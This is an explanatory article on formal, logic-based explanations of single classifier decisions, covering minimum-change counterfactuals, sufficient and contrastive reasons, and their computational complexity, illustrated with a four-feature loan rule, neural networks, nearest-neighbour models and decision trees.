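# Explaining a single model decision by formal queries: smallest change, sufficient reasons and the existence of explanations

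## What does it mean to ask a formal question about one decision?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. For example, it might label a loan application "approve" or "reject", or a photograph of a digit "0" or "1". Most classifiers today are built by machine learning. An algorithm sets their parameters from examples, and nobody writes down the reasons for any particular decision. Researchers in explainable AI try to supply such reasons afterwards. One part of the field, formal or logic-based explainability, treats an explanation as the answer to a *query*, a mathematically defined question about the classifier. An answer to a query is therefore either right or wrong, and a proof or a counterexample can settle which.

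The queries in this field are *local* and *post-hoc*. A local explanation concerns a model's decision on one input, rather than the general relationships the model has learned from its data. A post-hoc explanation concerns a trained model, which the explainer studies without changing. For example, "Why did the bank reject this applicant?" is a local, post-hoc question, while "Does the bank's model favour people with savings?" is a global one.

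Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, imagine a journal that receives so many submissions that a machine decides which to accept. A rejected author demands an explanation. The editor could reply that a better motivation and at least two fewer formulas would have been enough for acceptance. Or the editor could say that the paper has more than 10 pages in type smaller than 11 point, which leads to rejection regardless of its other content. The editor could also say that the journal accepts only 1 in 20 of the papers that don't cite it, and advise the author to add some references.

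All three replies could be true of the same rejection, but they answer different queries. The reply about motivation and formulas describes a *minimum change*, and is the useful one for someone who wants to resubmit. Page count and type size together form a *sufficient reason*, because those two facts alone settle the outcome. The remark about citations relies on *counting completions*, which means measuring how often papers with one known property get in when everything else may vary, so it gives the author odds rather than a guarantee.

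Barceló and colleagues use these queries to compare kinds of model by how much computation it takes to answer them. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) counts their work among the earliest studies of that computation. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that the amount of computation is the right measure of interpretability, since most definitions of interpretability refer to human judgement. A reader can use the queries without accepting the comparison.

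### The model, its inputs and a loan rule

In the simplest setting, a model is a function M from {0,1}ⁿ to {0,1}. It takes n yes/no features and returns one yes/no output. An *instance* is one complete input, a vector of n zeros and ones. The definitions don't depend on how the model arrives at its output, but this greatly affects how much computation it takes to answer a query.

The restriction to yes/no values is less limiting than it looks. *Logic for Explainable AI* (Darwiche, 2023) gives the example of a decision tree over age and body mass index, which are both numbers. The tree only compares age with 18 and 40, which gives three ranges, and it divides body mass index into four. It treats any two people in the same ranges identically, so infinitely many inputs reduce to twelve cases. The queries can also handle more than two classes. If a bank can grant a large loan, grant a small one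 or decline, and a customer with a small loan asks what would have earned the large one, it is enough to merge "small" and "decline" into "not large". *Additive Models Explained* (2025) restates the same queries for more general feature spaces, replacing the count of completions with the fraction that preserve the prediction.

Consider a bank that looks at four features: income (x1), a permanent contract (x2), a clean payment record (x3) and savings (x4). It approves an application if

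3·x1 + 2·x2 + x3 + x4 ≥ 5.

Three applicants come to the bank.

| Applicant | x1 income | x2 contract | x3 record | x4 savings | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 | approve |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 | approve |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | reject |

Without income, the score cannot exceed 4. With income, the applicant needs two more points, either from the contract or from the payment record and savings together. The rule is therefore equivalent to the formula x1 AND (x2 OR (x3 AND x4)) and to a decision tree with four test nodes. The tree tests income first and rejects if it is missing. It then tests for a permanent contract and approves if there is one. Otherwise it tests the payment record and then the savings, and approves only if both are in order. The rule approves five of the sixteen possible instances, and B is the only one of the five without a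 permanent contract.

A *partial instance* leaves some features open, marked ⊥. For example, (1,⊥,⊥,⊥) stands for an applicant with income about whom the bank knows nothing else. A *completion* is any instance made by filling in the open features. A partial instance with u open features has 2ᵘ completions, so (1,⊥,⊥,⊥) has eight.

### Four queries

Barceló and colleagues give the basic queries the following form. The last column holds the answers for applicant A.

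| Query | Input | Output | Answer for A = (1,1,1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change required | model M, instance x, number k | yes, if some instance y differs from x in at most k features and M(y) ≠ M(x) | k = 1: yes. Without income, (0,1,1,1) scores 4 |
| Check sufficient reason | model M, instance x, partial instance y that agrees with x | yes, if every completion of y has the same output as x | (1,1,⊥,⊥): yes. (1,⊥,⊥,⊥): no, because (1,0,0,0) scores 3 |
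| Minimum sufficient reason | model M, instance x, number k | yes, if x has a sufficient reason with at most k fixed features | k = 1: no. k = 2: yes, income and contract |
| Count completions | model M, partial instance y | the number of completions of y with output 1 | (1,⊥,⊥,⊥): 5 of 8 |

Applicant A has another sufficient reason besides income and contract, namely income, record and savings. Both sets are *subset-minimal*, meaning that neither would remain sufficient if any feature were dropped. Only the pair is *minimum*, meaning that no sufficient reason for A has fewer features. Of these two sets, only the set of three is a sufficient reason for B. For C, the lack of income is a sufficient reason by itself.

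A sufficient reason must guarantee the decision for every input that contains it, and there can be a huge number of such inputs. Darwiche shows a 16 × 16 image that a convolutional neural network (a type of network common in image recognition) classifies as the digit 0, with a sufficient reason of three white pixels out of 256. The network therefore labels every image with those three pixels white as 0. There are 2²⁵³ such images, most of which don't look like any digit, and no program could check them one by one.

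A question about changing the decision uses "there exists" where a sufficient reason uses "for all". *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) defines both kinds of reason for an instance v and a set S of its features. S is a sufficient reason if *for all* instances x that agree with v on S, M(x) = M(v). S is a *contrastive reason* if *there exists* an instance x that agrees with v outside S and has M(x) ≠ M(v). For A, income alone is a contrastive reason, and so is the pair of contract and record, since (1,0,0,1) scores only 4. The smallest contrastive reason contains exactly as many features as the minimum change alters.

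Two of the queries in the table take a number k and have a yes-or-no answer, whereas an applicant would simply ask for the smallest change or the smallest reason. Complexity theory conventionally uses yes/no questions because they are the easiest to classify, and restating the queries this way loses very little. If changing at most k features is enough, then so is changing at most k + 1, so the answer switches from "no" to "yes" only once as k grows. Someone who can answer the yes/no question can therefore find the size of the smallest change by halving the range each time, which takes about ten questions for 1,000 features. Conversely, someone who can find the smallest change can answer the yes/no question by comparing its size with k, so a proof that the yes/no question is hard also proves that finding the smallest change is hard.

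### What it means for a query to be hard

Four binary features give only 16 possible instances, which can be listed by hand, but 30 give about a billion, so methods that list every instance soon become impractical. Complexity theory describes how the work grows with the size of the input. Here the input is the instance together with the description of the model, such as the nodes of a tree or the weights of a network.

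**P** is the class of yes/no problems that some algorithm can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. Checking a sufficient reason for the loan rule is in P. To check whether income and contract are a sufficient reason for applicant A, we set the open features to their least favourable values and compute the score once. It is 5, so all four completions pass. The same method works for any weighted sum with a threshold, however many features it has.

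**NP** contains the problems for which a "yes" has a short certificate that anyone can check quickly. Minimum change required is in NP for neural networks because the altered instance is such a certificate, and checking it means counting the altered features and running the network twice. Barceló and colleagues prove that the query is *NP-complete* for neural networks, which puts it among the hardest problems in NP.

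Problems in **coNP** have short certificates for "no" answers. A single completion with a different output refutes a proposed sufficient reason, but a "yes" means that every completion gives the same output. Checking a sufficient reason for a neural network is coNP-complete.

**Σ₂ᵖ**, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, covers questions of the form "is there a choice such that, for all ..., ...?" In the minimum sufficient reason query, the choice is a set of at most k features, and the output must stay the same for all completions of that set. Checking a single candidate set is already a coNP question. For neural networks, the minimum sufficient reason query is Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

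**#P** (pronounced "sharp P") is the class of problems that involve counting the certificates for an instance of an NP problem, rather than deciding whether one exists. Counting completions is in #P, and for neural networks it is #P-complete.

Most theorists believe that P, NP and Σ₂ᵖ are all different and that #P is harder still, but nobody has proved it. Statements that a query is hard depend on that belief and on a *reduction*, a quick translation of one problem into another that preserves the answer.

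A reduction from logic to neural networks shows how this works. In a common type of network, each unit computes a weighted sum and passes it through the function relu(z) = max(0, z). Barceló and colleagues note that such units can compute logical operations on inputs of 0 and 1. For example, relu(1 − x) is NOT x, and relu(x₁ + ... + xₘ − (m − 1)) is AND, because it equals 1 only if all m inputs are 1. Any logical formula therefore has an equivalent network of similar size.

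A fast program for checking sufficient reasons in networks would also let us decide satisfiability quickly, and with it every problem in NP. Given a formula, we build its network and run it on any assignment of zeros and ones. If the output is 1, the formula is satisfiable. If it is 0, we use the program to check whether the partial instance with every feature open is a sufficient reason for that 0. If it is, no assignment satisfies the formula, and if it isn't, some assignment does. The translation has to start from satisfiability, which is already known to be hard, because a translation the other way would show only that checking sufficient reasons is no harder than satisfiability.

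Barceló and colleagues start from vertex cover for minimum change. Vertex cover is the problem of deciding whether a graph has a set of at most k nodes that touches every edge. For minimum sufficient reason in networks, they start from a problem about shortest implicants in logic.

Results of this kind concern the worst cases in a family of models as size increases, so they do not exclude a quick answer for a given network and a given applicant. "NP-complete" also does not mean "needs exponential time". Many researchers used to assume that 3-SAT, the satisfiability problem for formulas built from clauses of three variables or their negations, needs exponential time. OpenAI refuted this assumption, known as the Exponential Time Hypothesis, in October 2026. According to *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, the new algorithm's running time for n variables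 grows roughly as 2 to the power n·log log n/√(log n), which is less than exponential but more than any polynomial. This changes nothing for anyone who has to explain an actual model. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer can store.

### Where the queries came from, and their many names

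The idea of a minimal sufficient condition is much older than machine learning. In logic, an *implicant* of a formula is a conjunction of conditions that guarantees the formula is true, and a *prime* implicant is one that loses this guarantee if any condition is removed. Quine and McCluskey used prime implicants in the 1950s to shorten logical formulas. The loan rule has two, "x1 and x2" and "x1 and x3 and x4". *A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems* (2021) describes a prime implicant as a property of the whole classifier, which becomes a local explanation when it is also true of the instance in question. Applicant A satisfies both prime implicants and so has two subset-minimal sufficient reasons, while B satisfies only the longer one and so has one.

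Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, date the modern field to two papers from 2018 and 2019. Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, studied classifiers that compute a probability and compare it with a threshold. They started from the fact that such a classifier, however it works internally, specifies a function from features to yes or no. They converted that function into a decision diagram and used the diagram to find prime implicants.

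In one example, a model admits students based on four features: work experience, a first application, the entrance exam and grades. A student with all four in her favour has three minimal explanations, the shortest of which is work experience plus grades. Decisions on real data can have many more. For a classifier that predicts the party of a member of the US Congress from 16 votes, one Republican's record had 30 minimal explanations, the shortest of which contained nine votes.

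However, the diagram can grow exponentially large. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018) avoids converting the model into a diagram. It instead writes the model as a set of constraints and queries a *solver*, a program that decides whether constraints can all hold together. This made it possible to explain the decisions of neural networks, provided that the solver could handle the networks. The paper compares this method with the heuristic explainers of the time, which did not guarantee how close an explanation came to a smallest one.

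Their term for the result, *abductive explanation*, comes from an older branch of logic in which one looks for hypotheses that would entail an observation. Here the feature values are the hypotheses and the prediction is the observation. Some researchers have since disputed whether the name fits. Létoffé and colleagues reply that abduction requires hypotheses that are consistent with the theory and entail the observation. Feature values taken from an actual instance are always consistent with the model, and a sufficient set of them is by definition one that entails the prediction. The argument looks sound, and the definition of the query doesn't depend on the name anyway.

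Since several groups arrived at the same notions from different directions, most of them have more than one name.

| Notion | Other names in the literature |
|---|---|
| Sufficient reason, minimal or not | weak abductive explanation, implicant |
| Subset-minimal sufficient reason | abductive explanation (AXp), PI-explanation, prime implicant explanation |
| Minimum sufficient reason | minimum or cardinality-minimal abductive explanation |
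| Contrastive reason, minimal or not | weak contrastive explanation |
| Subset-minimal contrastive reason | contrastive explanation (CXp), necessary reason |
| Minimum change required | robustness |
| Check sufficient reason | implicant check |

The most confusing term is "sufficient reason", because papers define it differently. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) reserves it for subset-minimal sets, whereas Barceló and colleagues apply it to any set that determines the output, including the whole instance. The safest usage is the wider one, with "subset-minimal" or "minimum" added where it applies.

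Some authors use "counterfactual" for a contrastive reason, but a contrastive reason only names features, while a counterfactual is a complete altered instance. The difference is small with yes/no features, because each has only one other value, but it matters in a medical example from Darwiche. A classifier returns "yes" for a patient with diabetes, excess weight and blood type A, and weight and blood type together form a contrastive reason. Changing them to underweight and type O reverses the decision, but changing them to underweight and type AB does not.

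Security researchers call much the same thing an *adversarial example*, an input altered slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong. *EXPLAINER* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2026) represents a contrastive explanation by the part of the instance that stays fixed, so the smallest change corresponds to a *maximum* contrastive explanation. For applicant A, this explanation is written (⊥,1,1,1), where ⊥ marks income, the only feature that has to change.

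## What is the smallest change that would alter the decision?

Someone whose application fails usually wants to know what to do differently, and would rather do as little as possible. In its yes/no form, the minimum change query asks whether altering k features is enough. The optimisation form drops k and asks for the cheapest change itself:

minimise cost(x, y) over all instances y with M(y) ≠ M(x).

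Any input y with a different output is a counterfactual, so the query is to find the nearest one. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, leave the measure of distance open because it depends on the application. The simplest measure is the number of features that differ. For numerical features, common choices are the ℓ1 distance, which adds up the sizes of the changes, and the ℓ2 distance, which is straight-line distance. The basic query does not require that the applicant be able to make the change.

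In the loan example, applicant B has three smallest changes, because losing the income, the clean record or the savings is enough for a rejection. Applicant C needs only an income. An applicant with only a clean payment record scores 1 and needs two changes, an income and either a contract or savings.

The size of the smallest change also measures how stable a decision is. If the smallest change alters three features, changing only one or two cannot flip the output. Security researchers want to know this about adversarial examples, and Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, call the distance to the nearest one the *minimum adversarial distortion*. Any counterfactual gives an upper bound on the minimum distance, and an applicant can act on it even if a closer one exists, but a security engineer needs a proof that none does.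 An exact answer to the query provides both the counterfactual and the proof.

### Trees and linear scores

For a decision tree, Barceló and colleagues work from the leaves up to the root. They label each node with the fewest features, among those tested from that node downwards, that we must flip to reach a leaf with the opposite decision. Leaves with the opposite decision get 0, and leaves with the original decision get ∞ because no flip below them can help. At a test node, they take the number of the child on the branch that matches the instance, add one to the number of the other child, and keep the smaller result.

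For applicant A, the opposite decision is "reject", and A has the value 1 for every feature.

| Test node | Keep the 1 | Flip to 0 | Node's number |
|---|---|---|---|
| x4 savings | 0 + ∞ = ∞ | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 |
| x3 record | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 |
| x2 contract | 0 + ∞ = ∞ | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 |
| x1 income | 0 + 2 = 2 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 |

The root's number is 1 because flipping income alone changes the decision. The contract node's number is 2 because, if A keeps the income, A must lose both the contract and either the clean record or the savings before the bank rejects A.

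This calculation visits each node once, so it takes time proportional to the size of the tree. It works because no path tests the same feature twice. If one did, it could require an income at one node and no income at another, and we would be counting the changes needed to follow a path that no applicant can take. The method also works if branches rejoin, which makes the tree a *free binary decision diagram*. Barceló and colleagues prove the result for these diagrams, extending an earlier proof by Shih, Choi and Darwiche for a narrower kind.

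A linear score is even simpler. For an approved applicant, the importance of a feature is the number of points the score loses when we flip it. A's features have importances of 3, 2, 1 and 1. We flip the most important first, and the score falls from 7 to 4, which is below 5, so one change is enough. Negative weights work the same way. If the bank also subtracted five points for a recent default, A could lose five points by acquiring one, so we would flip that feature first. For a rejected applicant, we rank the features by how many points a flip would add.

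This greedy method is exact because flipping a feature changes the score by a fixed amount, regardless of which other features are flipped. Flipping the k most important features therefore lowers the score at least as much as flipping any other k. If that doesn't change the decision, flipping any other k features won't either.

The method also relies on treating every flip as an equally large change. If a change in income counted as ten times as large as a change in savings, we would need to find the set of flips with the smallest total size that removes more than two of A's points. This is a version of the knapsack problem, which involves choosing items by both weight and value, and it is NP-hard in general.

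### Why the query is hard for neural networks

In a neural network, the effect of one flip can depend on the other flips. Barceló and colleagues use this to translate vertex cover into minimum change. We can illustrate the translation with a graph of four nodes in a row, a, b, c and d, with edges a–b, b–c and c–d. The goal is to find the fewest nodes that touch every edge.

We create one yes/no feature for each node, where 1 means that the node is in the cover. A set of nodes is a cover exactly when it satisfies the formula

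(a OR b) AND (b OR c) AND (c OR d).

A ReLU network can compute this formula with one hidden unit per edge. The unit for a–b computes relu(1 − a − b), which is 1 if the edge is uncovered and 0 otherwise. The output unit subtracts all the hidden values from 1 and applies relu again, so it gives 1 only if every edge is covered.

Now we ask for the minimum change at the instance (0,0,0,0), which stands for the empty set of nodes.

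| Features flipped to 1 | Uncovered edges | Output |
|---|---|---|
| none | a–b, b–c, c–d | 0 |
| b | c–d | 0 |
| a and d | b–c | 0 |
| b and c | none | 1 |

No single node touches all three edges, so the smallest cover has two nodes and the smallest change alters two features. The same construction works for every graph with at least one edge. The graph has a cover of at most k nodes exactly when flipping at most k features can change the output. A program that quickly found the smallest change in networks would therefore also quickly solve vertex cover, and so every problem in NP.

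The greedy method has no fixed ranking to use here, because flipping b covers two new edges at the start but only one if we have already flipped c. This network has only one hidden layer, so depth doesn't cause the difficulty.

### Nearest neighbours: the distance decides

A *nearest-neighbour classifier* stores its training examples instead of learning weights. It gives a new input the majority class among the closest few examples. *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues, 2026) shows that how hard it is to find an input's closest counterfactual depends on how we measure distance.

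With straight-line distance, the query can be answered in polynomial time if the number of neighbours is fixed. The points closer to one training example than to another form a half-space, which a single linear inequality describes. For each choice of examples to win the vote, the inputs that give this result therefore form a region with flat sides. An algorithm can try every choice, find the nearest point in each region by convex quadratic programming, a standard method, and keep the closest.

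The number of regions grows as the number of training examples raised to a power proportional to the number of neighbours. This is manageable for one or three neighbours. Barceló and colleagues also show that, under a widely held assumption, the exponent in any algorithm's running time must grow with the number of neighbours. If the number of neighbours is part of the input instead of fixed, the query becomes NP-complete.

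With ℓ1 distance, the query is NP-complete even for a single neighbour and two training examples, one approved and one rejected. The proof encodes a knapsack problem. The instance has the value 0 for every feature. On each feature, the approved example lies some distance w away and the rejected example lies slightly nearer. Moving the feature from 0 towards w at first brings the instance closer to both examples equally, which doesn't help. Only the last short stretch brings it closer to the approved example and further from the rejected one. It therefore makes sense to move a feature either the full distance w or not at all. Choosing which features to move within a limited total distance then amounts to choosing which items to pack.

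For yes/no features, where distance is the number of features that differ, the query is NP-complete for every odd number of neighbours.

Useful answers are still possible on moderate data despite these results. In one example, a nearest-neighbour classifier using a single neighbour was trained to tell handwritten 4s from 9s in black-and-white images of 784 pixels. It labelled a test image as a 4, and the closest counterfactual, labelled as a 9, differed by 13 pixels. These pixels were where the two digits differ in shape. In timing experiments on a laptop, again with one neighbour, Barceló and colleagues found that solvers could handle hundreds of features and up to about a thousand training examples.

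### Searching without a proof

Most software for counterfactuals does not attempt the exact query. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed in 2017 to merge the two aims, a different output and a low cost, into one quantity to minimise:

loss(M(y), target) + λ · cost(x, y).

The loss measures how far the output for y is from the output we want, and the positive number λ sets how much the cost matters. For the loan rule, let the loss be 0 if the decision is the one we want and 1 if it is not, and let the cost be the number of altered features. Leaving the application unchanged then gives a total of 1. If λ is greater than 1, even a single change gives a total above 1, so the lowest total comes from the unchanged application, which is not a real counterfactual. If λ is below 1/4, every real counterfactual gives a total below 1, because there are only four features to alter, so the smallest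 change that alters the decision has the lowest total.

When the model's output varies smoothly with its inputs, a program can minimise this quantity by *gradient descent*. It calculates how a small shift in each feature would affect the total, takes a small step in the best direction and repeats. A decision tree's output changes in jumps, so programs for trees often use *evolutionary* search, which randomly alters a pool of candidate inputs and keeps the best ones. Artelt and colleagues name DiCE (Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, 2020) as an example, which is meant to offer several different counterfactuals for the same instance.

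Running the model on the result of such a search confirms that it is a counterfactual, but not that it is the smallest. Suppose that a search for applicant A reaches (1,0,0,1), where A has lost the contract and the clean record. The score is 4, so the bank rejects. Restoring the contract raises the score to 6, and restoring the record raises it to 5, so the bank would approve in either case. A search that tries to improve its answer by undoing one change at a time therefore stops here with two changes, although losing the income alone would have been enough for a rejection.

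### Can a fast method at least come close?

A counterfactual might still be useful if we know it is at most twice as large as necessary. The usual measure is the *approximation ratio*, the size of the change an algorithm returns divided by the size of the smallest change. We want a fast algorithm that guarantees a low ratio on every input.

The vertex cover construction does not rule out such an algorithm, because repeatedly picking an uncovered edge and adding both of its endpoints gives a cover at most twice the minimum size. Weng and colleagues obtain a stronger limit from *set cover*, the problem of choosing the fewest sets that together contain every element of a collection. Their network has one yes/no feature for each set and one hidden unit for each element, and outputs 1 when the chosen sets contain every element. Earlier work had proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm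 for set cover can guarantee a ratio better than about ln n for a collection of n elements. By this construction, the same limit applies to minimum change in ReLU networks with n neurons. Weng and colleagues also prove it for real-valued inputs with ℓ1 distance.

The logarithm grows slowly, from about 7 for a thousand neurons to about 14 for a million. An applicant could still reasonably object to a list of seven changes when one would change the decision.

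In these networks, it is easy to find *some* counterfactual, because setting every feature to 1 selects all the sets, but it is hard to find a small one. The limit also applies to the security engineer's problem of certifying a safe distance. If a fast program could certify a distance of at least one fifth of the true minimum, multiplying its answer by five would give an estimate between one and five times the minimum. No fast program can guarantee such an estimate for large networks, so none can guarantee that certified distance.

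Weng and colleagues also make a statement about running times, but it assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis and lost its support when OpenAI refuted that hypothesis. The ln n limit still holds because it needs only P ≠ NP. Trained networks can be easier to analyze than the worst case. On small networks where an exact solver could find the true minimum, Weng and colleagues' fast lower bounds were within a factor of two to three of it, and their programs ran more than 10,000 times faster than the solver.

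Artelt and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a solution within a factor of 2^p(n) of the optimum, for any polynomial p(n), where n is the size of the model. This holds for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, averages of decision trees and nearest-neighbour models. However, the factor applies to the combined quantity of Wachter and colleagues, which includes prediction loss as well as the size of the change, and the models output a number instead of a class.

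In the proof, Artelt and colleagues turn a 3-SAT formula into a network that outputs 0 for inputs that encode a satisfying assignment and at least M for all others, where M is a large number they can choose. The target output is 0, the loss is the squared error and λ is 1. Suppose the penalty for changing the input is at most 10 and an algorithm guarantees a ratio of 2²⁰, or about a million. The proof then sets M to about 3,239. An input that satisfies the formula has no loss, so its total of loss and penalty is at most 10. Any other input has a total of at least M², or about 10.5 million, which is more than 2²⁰ times as much. If the formula is satisfiable, the algorithm must therefore return a satisfying assignment to meet the guarantee. The same argument works for larger ratios with a larger M.

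This gap comes entirely from the prediction loss. With yes/no features, fast methods cannot return counterfactuals exponentially larger than necessary, because a counterfactual alters at least one feature and at most all of them. For a model with 50 features, the ratio between the sizes of two counterfactuals never exceeds 50. The proof shows that reaching the target output at all is hard.

Artelt and colleagues point out that their problem becomes minimum change when λ is small enough, which is correct for exact solutions. However, an approximation ratio for the combined objective is not a ratio of distances. For ReLU networks, the link with satisfiability already implies that reaching a different output is hard. The new theorem extends this hardness to other models and to the softer objective that software minimises. Weng and colleagues' result is still more informative about the size of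 the smallest change, since it holds even where counterfactuals are easy to find.

Both results cover yes/no features. For numerical features and models without a convenient structure, Artelt and colleagues say the quality of gradient-based answers is largely unexplored. They suggest settling for a reasonable counterfactual instead of the best one.

### Changes that must survive retraining

The smallest change is calculated for a fixed model, but an applicant may need months to make that change, and the bank may retrain its model in the meantime. Marzari, Leofante and colleagues (2024), in *Rigorous Probabilistic Guarantees for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, describe an unemployed 25-year-old with a low credit rating who is told that a medium rating would get the loan approved. If the bank retrains its model while the applicant is improving the rating, the new model may still reject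 the improved application, and the bank may be liable for its contradictory statements.

The smallest change is especially likely to fail after retraining, because it often takes the applicant only just across the line. Once applicant C has an income, C's application is identical to B's and scores exactly 5. If retraining lowers the weight of income from 3 to 2.9, the score becomes 4.9 and the bank rejects C. If C makes a second change and also obtains a permanent contract, the score is 7, and C would still reach 5 even if each of the four weights fell by 0.5.

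Marzari and colleagues call a counterfactual *robust* if it keeps its new output under every permitted shift of the model. One common definition permits any shift that moves each parameter by no more than a set amount. For the loan rule, we can check robustness by setting every weight to its least favourable value. For ReLU networks, Marzari and colleagues prove that deciding whether a given counterfactual is *not* robust is NP-complete. Their proof again reduces from 3-SAT, but the input now stays fixed and the weights encode the assignment. One part of the network turns each adjustable weight into "true" or "false", and another detects weights that stand for neither.

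This theorem concerns checking an existing counterfactual. Finding the smallest robust counterfactual is at least as hard as finding the smallest ordinary one, because the two problems are the same when no model shift is permitted. The question also has the form "is there a change such that, for all permitted models, ...?", which is typical of Σ₂ᵖ. In their survey of known results, Artelt and colleagues list the problem only as NP-hard for ReLU networks.

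Because an exact check takes so much computation, Marzari and colleagues sample models from the permitted range and derive a probabilistic bound on how far the model can shift before the counterfactual stops being valid. If at least 0.5% of the permitted models rejected the application, the chance that 1,000 random samples would all approve it is below 1%. So 1,000 approvals in a row are good evidence that fewer than 0.5% reject, though the bank could still end up with one of the models that reject.

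The guarantee also depends on what counts as a plausible retraining. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks With Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023) considers "naturally-occurring" changes, in which the parameters may change a lot as long as the model's predictions stay the same on average and vary little near the training data. Marzari and colleagues prove that a naturally-occurring change need not keep the parameters within a set distance, and that a change within that distance need not be naturally-occurring. A counterfactual that is safe under one definition may therefore fail under the other, so a bank that promises robustness has to specify which kind of retraining it means.

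## Which features are enough to settle the decision?

A sufficient reason gives features that were enough to settle a decision, rather than the smallest change that would have reversed it. Applicant A has two subset-minimal sufficient reasons, {1,2} and {1,3,4}, where the numbers refer to features.

Sufficient reasons give rise to three separate tasks, which differ greatly in cost.

| Task | Question about applicant A | Answer |
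|---|---|---|
| Check a given set | Do income and savings settle the approval? | No, (1,0,0,1) scores 4 |
| Find a subset-minimal set | Which set settles it and contains nothing superfluous? | {1,2} or {1,3,4} |
| Find a minimum set | Which set settles it with the fewest features? | {1,2} |

The other two tasks build on checking. For a linear score, we set the open features to their least favourable values and see whether the decision stays the same. For a decision tree, Barceló and colleagues delete every branch that contradicts the fixed features and look at the leaves still reachable from the root. If all of these leaves give the same decision, the set is sufficient. With income, record and savings fixed at 1, the loan tree can still branch on the contract, but both branches lead only to approval. Both checks take time proportional to the size of the model. For a neural network, checking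 is coNP-complete.

### Dropping one feature at a time

*Logic-Based Explainability in AI* (Marques-Silva, 2022) gives a simple procedure for finding a subset-minimal reason. The procedure starts with the whole instance, which is always sufficient, and goes through the features in some order. It drops a feature if the current set would still be sufficient without it, and otherwise keeps it. For applicant A and the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the procedure runs as follows.

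| Feature tried | Set without it | Worst completion | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 income | {2,3,4} | (0,1,1,1) | 4 | keep |
| x2 contract | {1,3,4} | (1,0,1,1) | 5 | drop |
| x3 record | {1,4} | (1,0,0,1) | 4 | keep |
| x4 savings | {1,3} | (1,0,1,0) | 4 | keep |

The result is {1,3,4}. In the order 4, 3, 2, 1, the procedure drops savings and then the record, because the worst score is still 6 after the first removal and 5 after the second. It keeps the contract and the income, because dropping the contract would lower the worst score to 3 and dropping the income would lower it to 2. The result is {1,2}.

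Both results are subset-minimal because sufficiency is *monotone*, meaning that adding a feature to a sufficient reason gives another sufficient reason. This holds because fixing more features leaves fewer completions that could change the decision. Suppose the procedure ends with a set S that contains feature i. When it tested whether i could be dropped, its current set T contained all of S, and it kept i because T without i was not sufficient. S without i is a subset of T without i, so it is not sufficient either. Removing several features from S also leaves an insufficient set, because that set is contained in S without just one of them.

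The procedure makes one check per feature, so an image of 784 pixels needs 784 checks, although its pixels have 2⁷⁸⁴ subsets. For trees and linear scores each check is fast, so the whole task is in P. For a neural network, each check needs a solver or verifier. The proof would fail for reasons that only have to hold for most completions, because fixing another feature can then lower the share of completions with the right output.

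Whoever runs the procedure chooses the order in which it tries to drop features, and this order can change the explanation. For applicant A, the procedure drops the contract only if it tries the contract before both the record and the savings. This happens in 8 of the 24 possible orders, which give {1,3,4}. The other 16 give {1,2}. A bank that would rather not mention contracts can try that feature first and tell A about {1,3,4}. This reason is correct, but A cannot tell from it that another sufficient reason includes the contract.

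### Redundant tests on a tree's path

In a decision tree, every instance follows one path from the root to a leaf, and the tests on that path settle the outcome. The path therefore seems to supply a sufficient reason with no extra computation. Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021), in *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees*, call this the *direct reason* and note that it can contain any number of redundant features.

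Applicant B's path tests all four features. B has an income, no permanent contract, a clean record and savings. But {1,3,4} is already sufficient. An explanation copied from the path would imply that the approval depended partly on B not having a permanent contract, although a contract would have raised B's score from 5 to 7.

*On Explaining Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2020) shows how many more features a decision tree can test than are needed to settle a decision. It considers rules that group n features into pairs and approve if both features of any pair are present. In its example, the last pair has both features and every other pair has only its first. The tree tests all n features before it approves, although the last two are enough. Pruning does not help, because removing any node from the tree would make some of its decisions wrong.

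No tree for the loan rule avoids redundant paths either, and the tree described earlier has three among its five. According to *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (2022), a tree has no redundant paths only if each path is a prime implicant of its decision. In such a tree, an applicant with only an income and a contract would have to follow the path "x1 and x2", and B would have to follow "x1 and x3 and x4". Applicant A satisfies both, but each applicant follows only one path in a tree, so the two paths cannot both exist.

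Izza and colleagues measured redundancy in decision trees that two programs, ITI and IAI, trained on public data sets. On average, 46.9% of the paths in ITI's trees and 32.1% of those in IAI's contained unnecessary tests. These paths covered 37.7% of all possible inputs for ITI and 20.1% for IAI, though many of those inputs may never occur. IAI's trees had at most six tests per path. In the paths with unnecessary tests, an average of 17% to 45% of the tests could be removed, depending on the data set, which is at most about three tests per path. Removing them took well under a second per tree on average.

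Izza and colleagues conclude from these results that trees can hardly count as interpretable in some settings. This conclusion depends on measuring interpretability by brevity. A path with a superfluous test is still a correct sufficient reason, and it shows how the tree reached its decision. A superfluous test does more harm if it concerns something sensitive. Marques-Silva gives the example of a tree that predicts loan defaults and tests the applicant's ethnic group first. The subtrees below that test are identical, so the group never affects the prediction, but it appears on every path.

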